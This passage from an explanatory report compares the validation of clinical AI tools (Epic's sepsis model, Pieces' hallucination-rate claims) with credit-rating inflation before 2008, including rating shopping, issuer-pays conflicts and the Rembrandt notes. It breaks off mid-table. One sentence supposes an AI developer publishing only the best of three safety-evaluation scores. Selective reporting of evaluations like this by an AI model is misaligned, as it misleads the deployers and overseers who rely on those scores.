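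Results elsewhere differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Some hospitals may therefore have got the performance Epic described, but they could not have known this without testing the model themselves.

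### What the second version changed

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier criticisms of the inputs and the definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The table gives results with each system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

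| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic staff told the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting that this version had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Epic's figure held up well this time. The new version also beat the old one at all four systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

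A hospital that looked only at the AUC would still misjudge how well the model would perform. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. One hospital's alert threshold also doesn't carry over to another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

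The results also depend on which patients and scores the researchers counted. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all cases. The AUC at Michigan falls from 0.82 to 0.72 if each score is counted separately rather than each visit once. On that stricter count, staff at the four systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

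These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. All four systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs as supplied by the vendor. The researchers also collected their data after the alerts had gone live. An alert could have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. However, sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives.

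By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Hospitals in the second group had four years of published evidence against their model and could get a better one from the same vendor. Some may have had local results that justified keeping the old version, but since so many organisations kept it, published tests don't seem to reliably change which models deployers use.

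### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination" rate

Pieces, a company in Dallas, sells software that uses generative AI to draft summaries of patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries of inpatient care. A hallucination here is a wrong or misleading statement in a summary. Pieces said its "severe hallucination rate" was below one in 100,000 and its "critical hallucination rate" was below 0.001%, which is the same figure.

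In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with the company. The state's Attorney General said an investigation had found these figures likely inaccurate, and that they may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

An error rate like this means little without its definition. Suppose a summary gives a patient's dose as 5 mg when it is 50 mg. One company might call this severe because it could cause harm, while another might count only errors that did cause harm, or only those that nobody corrected before a doctor read the summary. The rate could also be per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries. Over 5.4 million summaries, that would be about 1,080 severe errors, compared with 54 if the rate were one per 100,000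 summaries. Finally, a reviewer who misses half the errors will report half the true rate.

The settlement deals mainly with this problem. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either explain clearly what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also tell hospital staff how far to rely on its products. The agreement involved no payment, according to Healthcare Dive. It lasts five years, though the state can end it after one year if the company asks.

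Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", and it maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the figures, so the settlement does not establish that they were false. The settlement is still a good model for what other hospitals should demand from a vendor: the definition of the error, the unit it is counted in and the method of finding it.

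Far more hospitals now need to ask about vendors' figures, because the use of generative AI in US hospitals roughly doubled in a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 61% of hospitals used generative AI built into the health record in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Including other generative AI, the 2025 figure was 77%. About a third of hospitals used AI to summarise records for handovers between nurses, and a similar share used it to write discharge summaries.

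### How much testing a very low rate needs

Suppose a hospital agrees with the vendor on a definition and wants to confirm a rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries. The 3/*n* rule from the payroll company's test runs applies here too. After *n* independent summaries with no severe errors, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. It needs about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to bring that bound down to one in 100,000. If it finds one, it needs about 474,000 in total, and if it finds two, about 630,000.

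Checking 300,000 summaries against the records at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Another AI model could check them much faster, but the hospital would then have to find out how often that model overlooks a severe error. The summaries must also be independent of one another. If the software copies one mistake into a patient's summary every day for a week, those seven summaries provide much less information than seven from different patients.

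Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, so its claim was possible to support. A vendor making such a claim should be able to say how many summaries someone checked. If reviewers checked 3,000 and found no severe errors, the data support a rate below one in 1,000. That may be acceptable for the hospital's purpose, but the advertised rate was a hundred times lower.

A small test can still refute the claim. Suppose a hospital checks 300 summaries and finds one severe error. If the advertised rate were true, the chance of finding one or more would be about 0.3%. The 95% range for the true rate would run from roughly one in 12,000 to one in 54. Even the low end is eight times the advertised maximum. The vendor might say the error does not meet its definition of severe, so the hospital should get that definition in writing before testing.

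Checking the same 300 summaries would very probably reveal problems that are more common. An error that affects 1% of summaries has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the 300. The hospital can also deliberately choose difficult cases, such as patients whose medication changed several times or who had very long stays. These cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, but they help staff learn where to double-check.

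Testing sepsis alerts requires much less data because sepsis is fairly common and the health record eventually contains most of the evidence. With 100 cases of sepsis, a hospital can estimate the model's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. If 4% of its patients have sepsis, that takes 2,500 stays. The hospital can first run the model without displaying alerts, which also prevents them from influencing the results.

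### Which hospitals test for themselves

Checking a model on a hospital's own patients is called *local validation*. The most recent national figures come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had tested it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% had monitored it after introducing it, according to Healthcare Dive. These figures can make testing look more thorough than it was, because they include hospitals that tested only some of their models. ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office that published them, noted that fewer hospitals tested most or all.

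*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives stricter numbers. About 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had tested most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all of them. A third did none of these things for most of their models. Hospital staff answered for their own hospitals, and about half of the hospitals did not respond. "Tested" might mean anything from a study like Michigan's to a brief look at a few dozen cases.

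Testing seems to have become more common. MedTech Dive reports that in 2023, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. But among hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, 28% already used generative AI in 2024. Richwine and colleagues cover adoption in 2025 but not testing, so it is unclear whether testing has kept up with the rapid growth in adoption since then.

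Independent hospitals tested their AI models less than members of larger hospital groups did in 2023. They have fewer people who can extract and analyse the data, and a small hospital also has fewer cases to test a model on. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year and a 4% sepsis rate would see 40 cases a year. Even with more money for analysts, it could measure its model's sensitivity only to within about 15 percentage points after a full year of testing.

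Small hospitals could pool their results. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own records and shared only the results, so no patient data had to leave the hospital. Twenty small hospitals could get a useful average this way, but the differences among the four systems Wong and colleagues studied suggest that each hospital should still track how many of its own alerts are correct.

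The need is growing, especially at small hospitals. Critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote, are still less likely than others to use predictive AI. But Richwine and colleagues find no clear difference for generative AI after accounting for other characteristics such as size and group membership. Many of the hospitals least able to test a tool that writes about patients are therefore buying one.

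### What vendors have to disclose

Hospitals that cannot run their own tests depend more on what vendors tell them. Since January 2025, US rules have required vendors of federally certified health record software to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what it is and isn't meant for, and what data its developer used to train and test it. These disclosures, often called "model cards", can help a hospital decide what to ask, such as how the developer defined sepsis, but the rule doesn't require anyone to repeat the developer's tests.

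On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme, issued a final rule that removes this requirement. The rule also ends vendors' duty to manage the risks of these tools, including federal checks on whether they monitor declining performance (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and vendors still have to provide the information until then.

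ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination. Most public comments on the cards opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the cards' main readers are the people who buy and approve hospital software. This seems a strong reply, because a card can help them reject a bad tool even if no doctor opens it. The FDA also does not review many of the prediction tools built into health records.

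After December a hospital will have to ask for this information in its contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 facts at purchase and again with every update, and keeping a record of the AI outputs that staff override. A pilot of AI for approving treatments in advance under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, shows how informative such records can be. In Texas the system approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, which means they approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The outcome therefore depended heavily on human review, though this does not by itself show that the AI made mistakes, since a cautious system might send every doubtful request to a person.

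Large hospital groups can probably get such terms from most vendors. A small independent hospital has less bargaining power, and under the expiring rule it received the same 31 facts as everyone else without negotiating.

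## Credit ratings before 2008

A small hospital that can neither test a tool nor bargain for information would gain a lot from a trustworthy grade published by someone else. Bond investors have had published grades since 1909, when the American publisher John Moody issued a manual that gave letter grades to railroad bonds. Investors could at first ignore grades they disagreed with, but by 2007 regulations and their own funds' rules limited which bonds many of them could hold, based on the ratings. By then, the sellers of the bonds were paying for the ratings.

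The early ratings do seem to have informed people. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, point out that a modern rating could move prices even if it carried no information, simply because rules force investors to act on it. They therefore studied the 1909 ratings, which no rule yet used. Moody worked mostly from public information, but when he graded a bond lower than its price implied, its yield rose. (The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls.)

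### From opinion to permission

Ratings run from AAA at the top, through AA, A and BBB, down to C or D for bonds in or near default. Most grades have a plus and a minus version, and each step on this finer scale is a *notch*. Bonds at BBB-minus or above are "investment grade", and those below are "speculative grade".

US bank regulators gave this dividing line legal force in the 1930s. They first required banks to hold extra capital (funding from a bank's owners, who bear the first losses) against speculative-grade bonds and later banned banks from owning those bonds, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023). In 1951, insurance regulators began using ratings to assess insurers' investments. Ratings cost the regulators nothing and spared officials from judging thousands of bonds themselves.

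In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began using credit ratings to set how much capital stockbrokers needed. Because anyone could now start an agency and sell high grades to whoever wanted a lower requirement, the SEC counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or *recognised rating agencies*. It never officially defined the term (Coffee, 2011, *Ratings Reform*). Its staff asked whether professional users of ratings already considered an applicant credible, which a new agency would struggle to show before it had customers. Until 2006 the SEC rejected most applicants, apparently because it feared that newcomers would give high grades to win business.

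Lucas lists further rules for pension funds and savings banks in 1989 and for money market funds in 1991. Many funds also adopted their own limits, such as a pension board's instruction to buy only investment-grade bonds. If such a limit is strict, a manager has to sell a bond that falls below investment grade, whatever the manager thinks of it. This mechanical reliance on ratings is particularly harmful when many funds have to sell the same bond at once.

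Under a 2001 US rule, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for each $100 of a mortgage security rated AAA or AA, $8 if it was rated BBB and $16 if it was rated BB. These requirements applied whether or not banks and regulators agreed with the rating.

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, called this kind of permission a "regulatory licence" in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He argued that agencies had come to sell access to favourable treatment under the rules, and that they could keep selling it even if nobody learned anything from their ratings.

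Suppose everyone knows that a $500 million mortgage security deserves a BBB rating. A bank needs $40 million of capital to hold it at BBB, but only $8 million at AAA. If capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the higher rating saves it $3.2 million a year. The bank will therefore accept a lower yield, which lets the *issuer* (the security's seller) borrow more cheaply. Both are better off for having paid the agency, even though neither learns anything from the rating.

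The head of Moody's ratings business said much the same in a 1995 speech to the SEC that Lucas quotes. He warned that issuers would come to buy "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. Recognised agencies could then keep selling ratings even after investors stopped believing them.

The agencies' later success fits this argument but doesn't prove it. They kept Enron, an energy company, at investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. Yet the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Most of the increase came from rating complex securities, though, and investors may also have wanted help with those because they could not do the analysis themselves.

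### Why issuers began to pay

For six decades, investors bought the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its main competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did the same in 1974. This arrangement is called *issuer-pays*.

Rating agencies' move away from investor payment is usually attributed to photocopiers, which let one subscription serve many readers. But ratings are hard to sell to investors even without copiers, because a rating is only a few letters long and anyone who hears it can use it. Investors who didn't subscribe could also watch the price move when subscribers traded on a new rating. An agency that sells only to investors therefore earns much less than its work is worth to them. Coffee considers this free riding one of the main obstacles to returning to investor payment.

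Issuers also had reasons to pay. The Penn Central railroad collapsed in 1970 and defaulted on short-term debt that many buyers had thought safe, so sound companies wanted a way to reassure lenders. A company that hired an agency could also show it private forecasts and borrowing plans, which might produce a more accurate rating than public accounts would. It is unclear how much each reason mattered. The SEC's 1975 rule cannot have caused the switch, since both agencies had already made it, but the older rules for banks and insurers gave issuers a reason to want a rating.

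Issuer-pays let small investors see the same ratings as large ones without paying, but it meant that an agency's income came from firms that wanted high grades. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs investor-paid ratings* gives the traditional defence that an agency depends too heavily on investors' trust to risk it for any single fee. This was plausible while the agencies mainly rated ordinary companies. Coffee reports that no corporate client then provided more than 1% of an agency's business, so an agency could easily risk losing one.

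### What mortgage securities changed

A mortgage-backed security starts with a pool of home loans, often several thousand. An investment bank sells claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called *tranches*. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and each tranche above it loses money only after the ones below have lost everything. If the tranches below the AAA tranche make up 20% of the pool, AAA investors lose money only if losses on the loans exceed 20%. This protection is called *subordination*. In subprime deals, which pooled loans to borrowers with poor credit, AAA tranches averaged 82.4% of the total from 2001 to 2007, according to figures Coffee cites.

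A *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, repeats the process with a pool of bonds, which may themselves be tranches of mortgage deals. Suppose it holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. The chance of that is less than one in a million if the bonds fail independently, but 5% if they all fail together. The top tranche's rating therefore depends heavily on how closely the rating agencies assume failures are linked. They had little evidence on this for subprime mortgages, because house prices had not fallen nationwide since large-scale subprime lending began.

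These securities made the conflict of interest worse because the agencies now had a few very large customers. In 2007 six investment banks handled just over half of the market for mortgage-backed securities, and twelve handled more than 80%. Each bank continually brought deals to the agencies and could take them to a rival agency. A former Moody's manager told the Senate that managers could lose their jobs over even a small loss of market share.

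An issuer could also adjust the product until it got the grade it wanted. This was easier than changing a company's business to improve its rating, because a bank could quickly move the line between two tranches. Griffin and Tang (2009) report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. They add that a bank that could not agree with an agency could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

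Meanwhile the loans were getting worse. The share of subprime loans with little or no documentation of the borrower's finances rose from 28.5% in 2001 to 50.8% in 2006. Unlike auditors, the agencies had never checked the loan data they received, and a good model could not have made up for false information about borrowers' incomes. They had been able to rely on specialist firms that the investment banks hired to inspect samples of loans. The head of Clayton Holdings, one of those firms, said that a bank might have asked it to review 25–40% of a pool early in the decade but typically asked for 10% in 2006. Buyers who planned to keep the loans had 50–100% of them examined, according to a competing firm. Coffee suspects that the banks cut back mainly to avoid finding problems, since the inspections were cheap compared with the deals.

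### How choosing among honest ratings inflates them

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies each estimate a bond's quality, and that their errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *s*. Call the errors *X* and *Y*. If the issuer publishes only the higher rating, the published error is

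max(*X*, *Y*) = (*X* + *Y*)/2 + |*X* − *Y*|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference *X* − *Y* has standard deviation *s*√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the second term averages *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*. With three agencies the average bias is 3*s*/(2√π), or about 0.85*s*. If agencies are typically off by one notch, choosing the best of two ratings adds about half a notch, and choosing the best of three adds most of a notch.

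The effect is larger when a bond needs to pass a threshold. If a tranche falls short of AAA by *s*, a single agency will wrongly pass it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agency will wrongly pass it is 29% with two agencies and 40% with three.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If both agencies use similar models, their errors have a positive correlation *ρ*, and the bias from choosing between two falls to *s*√((1 − *ρ*)/π). At *ρ* = 0.5 that is 0.40*s*. Requiring two published ratings also helps, but an issuer that picks the best two of three still gains 0.42*s* on average. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached, but issuers did not have to reveal this.

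This practice is called *rating shopping*. An AI developer could get the same effect by running a safety evaluation under three equally reasonable settings and publishing only the best score. Each run would be genuine, but a deployer that saw only the published score could not tell that the developer had picked it from three.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) extend this simple case in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, arguing that complexity makes ratings shopping more profitable. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so *s* is small and an issuer gains little by comparing their ratings. They disagree more about a complicated one. If investors don't allow for the selection, issuers can even benefit from making a security harder to understand.

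In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model rating agencies that can inflate ratings to win business but risk losing future income if investors catch them. Some investors take ratings at face value. Inflating ratings is most profitable in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings. A second agency can make the problem worse, because issuers can take their business to it instead.

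In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) model a market in which no investor is fooled. A rating agency decides how much to spend on investigating a bond's quality. If a high rating brings a large enough regulatory advantage, the agency stops investigating and rates every bond highly. Investors know this but still buy the bonds for the regulatory advantage. The model makes Partnoy's argument precise but also limits it, because a smaller advantage can make ratings either more or less informative.

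Some evidence suggests that competition raised ratings. Coffee cites research by Becker and Milbourn, which found that companies received more investment-grade ratings and fewer speculative ones as Fitch, the third large agency, grew. Fitch's share of US ratings rose from 20% in 2000 to a peak of 45% in 2006.

In 2008, New York's attorney general tried to stop banks from shopping for ratings. He got the three agencies to charge for their preliminary reviews of mortgage deals, so that a strict agency would earn something even if the bank chose another. This had little effect. Lucas says banks got around it by not paying strict agencies for reviews in the first place.

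### Evidence that payment changed ratings

S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings in July 1974, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the difference disappeared. This is an unusually clean test of whether charging issuers raises ratings, because any general change in the economy or in companies' finances should have affected both agencies' ratings.

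Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This lowered the yield by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

The study doesn't establish which agency was right. S&P might have been too strict before 1974 or learned something favourable from issuers once they were paying it. But in the version published in 2012, Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, but it isn't clear that better information would. The effect also appeared before most of the later rules on ratings existed, which suggests that having issuers pay can raise ratings even without a large regulatory reward.

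The distortion appears to have been much larger for CDOs. Griffin and Tang obtained data that one of the three large agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the AAA tranche the agency approved with the one its own model supported. The approved tranche was larger in 84% of cases, and the average difference across the sample was 12.1 percentage points.

| CDOs grouped by the AAA share the model supported | Model's AAA share | Actual AAA share |
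|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | 85.3% |

The weakest deals therefore got the most help. An analyst can reasonably depart from a model if they know something it leaves out. Griffin and Tang tested several obvious factors of this kind, such as the CDO manager's experience and any insurance on the deal, and found that these did not explain the adjustments. The CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, a result repeated in the published version of the paper (Griffin and Tang 2012). If the analysts had been adding useful knowledge, those CDOs should have done no worse than the rest.

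The agency also applied a looser standard than it advertised. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met its published AAA limit on default probability, and most of the others met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its published standard and made no adjustments, these tranches would have averaged BBB and the whole sample would have been worth $86 billion less. Even an investor who had read the agency's published method would have been misled, because the agency wasn't following it.

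Rating agencies also seem to have favored large customers. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) compared mortgage securities with similar ratings from large and small issuers. The large issuers' securities later fell further in price, and the difference was concentrated in those sold between 2004 and 2006, when the market was booming.

Researchers disagree about how far issuers shopped for lenient ratings and how far agencies loosened their standards to compete. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that CDO tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This is consistent with shopping, since a single rating may mean that the other agencies were less generous. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more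 often than those rated by only one. They also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. The two papers measure different outcomes, and both practices could have been common. The upward adjustments are more worrying for investors, because they mean that a second rating could be less independent than it looked.

### Whether buyers looked past the AAA

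If investors had recognised the inflated ratings, they would have demanded higher yields on the worse securities. Manuel Adelino tested this in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), using mortgage securities from the years before the crisis. Below AAA, securities that sold at higher yields than others with the same rating were more likely to be downgraded or to default, so buyers had noticed risks that the rating did not reflect. Among AAA securities, the yield at issuance did not predict later performance.

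He, Qian and Strahan found that in 2004–2006 buyers of AAA securities demanded higher yields from large issuers than from small ones, which suggests that the buyers suspected rating agencies of favouring large issuers. Fabozzi and Vink (2012) found that buyers of UK mortgage securities also priced subordination and the type of loan separately from the rating. These results are compatible with Adelino's, because a buyer can apply a general discount for a large issuer without knowing which of its hundreds of securities will fail.

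AAA buyers had an economic reason to check less than other buyers. Someone who buys a risky tranche expects losses and has to estimate them. A bank treasurer or money market fund buys AAA partly to avoid that work, and the extra yield is too small to pay for examining thousands of loans. The rules also gave AAA buyers a reason not to check. The head of Citigroup told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have drawn his attention. Most of the money was in AAA tranches, so the investors who checked least held the largest part of the market.

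### Downgrades and losses

The Commission reports that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States had that rating. In 2006, Moody's gave it to 30 mortgage securities every working day. House prices began to fall that year, and borrowers who had expected to refinance their loans could not. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

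Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, including 500 tranches that fell by more than ten notches. A ten-notch fall takes a AAA tranche down to speculative grade. Coffee cites an estimate that 36% of the CDOs built on US asset-backed securities had defaulted by July 2008.

Despite the downgrades, many AAA investors eventually got nearly all their money back. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed US mortgage securities without government backing to the end of 2013. By then, those originally rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3%, and subprime AAA securities had done particularly well. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the AAA securities were only modestly misrated.

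AAA mortgage securities mostly did not become worthless, contrary to common belief, but this is only limited evidence that their ratings were sound. The study covers mortgage-backed securities and not the CDOs made from them, which did much worse. A 2.3% loss is small for a housing crash but large for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk. The average loss also doesn't show how far prices fell before they recovered. In July 2008, insuring the most junior AAA tranches of subprime deals cost between 11% and 56% of their face value up front, according to Lucas. An investor with borrowed money might have had to sell at the low prices this implied, and the buyer would have gained from the later recovery.

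The agencies' other defence was that nobody could have foreseen the crash. A single crash is weak evidence about whether a small probability was right. Falling house prices hit almost all the securities together, so the 45,000 ratings were not separate tests. But there is also evidence of inflated ratings that doesn't depend on the crash. Griffin and Tang compared the agency's ratings with its own model and standards. Coffee also points to bonds backed by commercial property loans. The quality of those loans had not noticeably declined, but agencies had allowed thinner and thinner subordination there too.

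Defenders of issuer-pays note that ratings still put securities in the right order. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, found that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even in the crisis. It concludes that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or issued by a government agency would. Correct ordering helps an investor choose between two mortgage securities, but it is not enough for a bank rule that treats an AAA rating as safe in absolute terms and sets capital requirements accordingly.

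Having investors pay for ratings wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Coffee argues that many investors wanted inflated ratings, which let them hold high-yielding securities while complying with rules meant to limit their risk. They also disliked downgrades of securities they already owned. Coffee still considers payment by issuers the main problem, and would either stop issuers from choosing their own rating agency or subsidise ratings that investors pay for. Partnoy and those who agree with him would reduce the legal role of ratings, which Congress set out to do in 2010.

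Issuer-pays and rules based on ratings are not enough to explain the failure, because company bonds had both and, as Coffee notes, their ratings did not fail in the same way. Mortgage securities differed in that a few large customers could redesign a complicated product until it passed, using data that the agencies did not check. A deployer judging an AI assurance should therefore ask who chose the assessor, who paid, and what the assessor could verify.

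### Ratings that stayed high without new fees

Lucas uses the collapse of the subprime market to test whether fees were the whole problem. If they were, ratings should have improved when the fees disappeared. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. By then, S&P had no new subprime business to win and needed to repair its badly damaged reputation.

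In July 2008 analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, examined 480 bonds in a widely used set of subprime indices and correctly predicted that 257 of them would lose all their principal. At the time, S&P still rated 39 of those 257 as investment grade and only 36 as CC, the grade Lucas considers right for a bond that is certain to default. Anyone could have seen the problem in market prices, since insuring the BBB-minus bonds in these indices already cost more than 90% of their face value.

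Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to rate these bonds. In his view, decades of payment by issuers and rules that relied on ratings had let the agency make money without being good at credit analysis, so changing who paid would not have made its ratings accurate. He worked at Moody's before and after the crisis and was an analyst at UBS when it made these forecasts, so he is partly comparing S&P with his own team. But the 257 bonds did fail, regardless of who made the prediction.

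The evidence for lack of skill is weaker than the evidence that the ratings were wrong. S&P may have hesitated to downgrade because doing so meant admitting an earlier mistake and could help someone suing it. Many investors would also have had to sell or find more capital after a downgrade. Lucas does answer the suggestion that S&P feared losing other business, by noting that most companies that bought its ratings had nothing to do with subprime mortgages and that the investment banks were publishing gloomy forecasts themselves.

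Fitch's record is also hard to explain by fees alone. Lucas blames Fitch more than any other agency for encouraging rating shopping, because it had spent years using lenient standards to win structured-finance business. But when the market collapsed, Fitch made the deepest downgrades to subprime securities, and its ratings were the most accurate of the three agencies', though still too high.

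## The Rembrandt notes and the right to rely on a rating

Investors who lost money on overrated securities had great difficulty recovering their losses from the rating agencies, but thirteen local councils in New South Wales, Australia, succeeded. They had bought notes that S&P rated AAA, and by October 2008 they had lost more than 90% of their investment. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jagot held S&P liable along with ABN Amro, the Dutch bank that designed the notes, and Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), the firm that sold them to the councils. Three appeal judges largely upheld the decision in 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes it as probably the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. Like many deployers, the councils had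 relied on an expert's grade that they could not reproduce.

### What the councils bought

The Rembrandt notes were *constant proportion debt obligations*, or CPDOs, which ABN Amro invented in 2006. Despite the name, the buyers' money backed a bet on the price of *credit default swaps* rather than a loan to a business. These swaps are a form of insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The seller of a swap collects a yearly premium, called the *spread*, and pays out if a company defaults. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

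The notes sold insurance against defaults by companies in two indices, and the insured amount was 15 times what the investors had put in. They replaced the contracts every six months and lost money if the spread, which is the price of the insurance, had risen, because they had sold the old contracts at the lower price. On a five-year contract, a rise of half a percentage point costs the seller roughly 2.25% of the insured amount. With 15 times the investors' money insured, that is a loss of about a third of their money, even if no company has defaulted.

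After a loss, the notes kept their exposure as high as the 15-times limit allowed, so that the higher premiums could make up the loss. This worked if spreads returned towards their usual level. ABN Amro compared the strategy to doubling your bets in a casino, and wrote that most of the time "you will be able to 'bet yourself out of the hole'". If the strategy succeeded, the notes stopped taking risk. If their value fell below 10% of the original investment, they closed, and investors got back what was left after fees.

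### How the notes got a AAA rating

S&P could rate the notes AAA only if they failed to pay in fewer than 0.728% of its model's simulations. ABN Amro knew this threshold and had hired two former S&P employees. It modelled the notes itself, found a set of inputs that passed, and pressed S&P to use them. S&P's model was adapted from one that ABN Amro had built for an earlier product.

| Input | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's rating model | Evidence at the time |
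|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of spreads | 25% | 15% | About 28% on average since the indices began |
| Long-term average spread | 100 basis points | 40 for one year, then 80 | S&P's own earlier estimate was 72 |
| Starting spread | 36 basis points | 36 | 29.4 on the day S&P rated the councils' notes |

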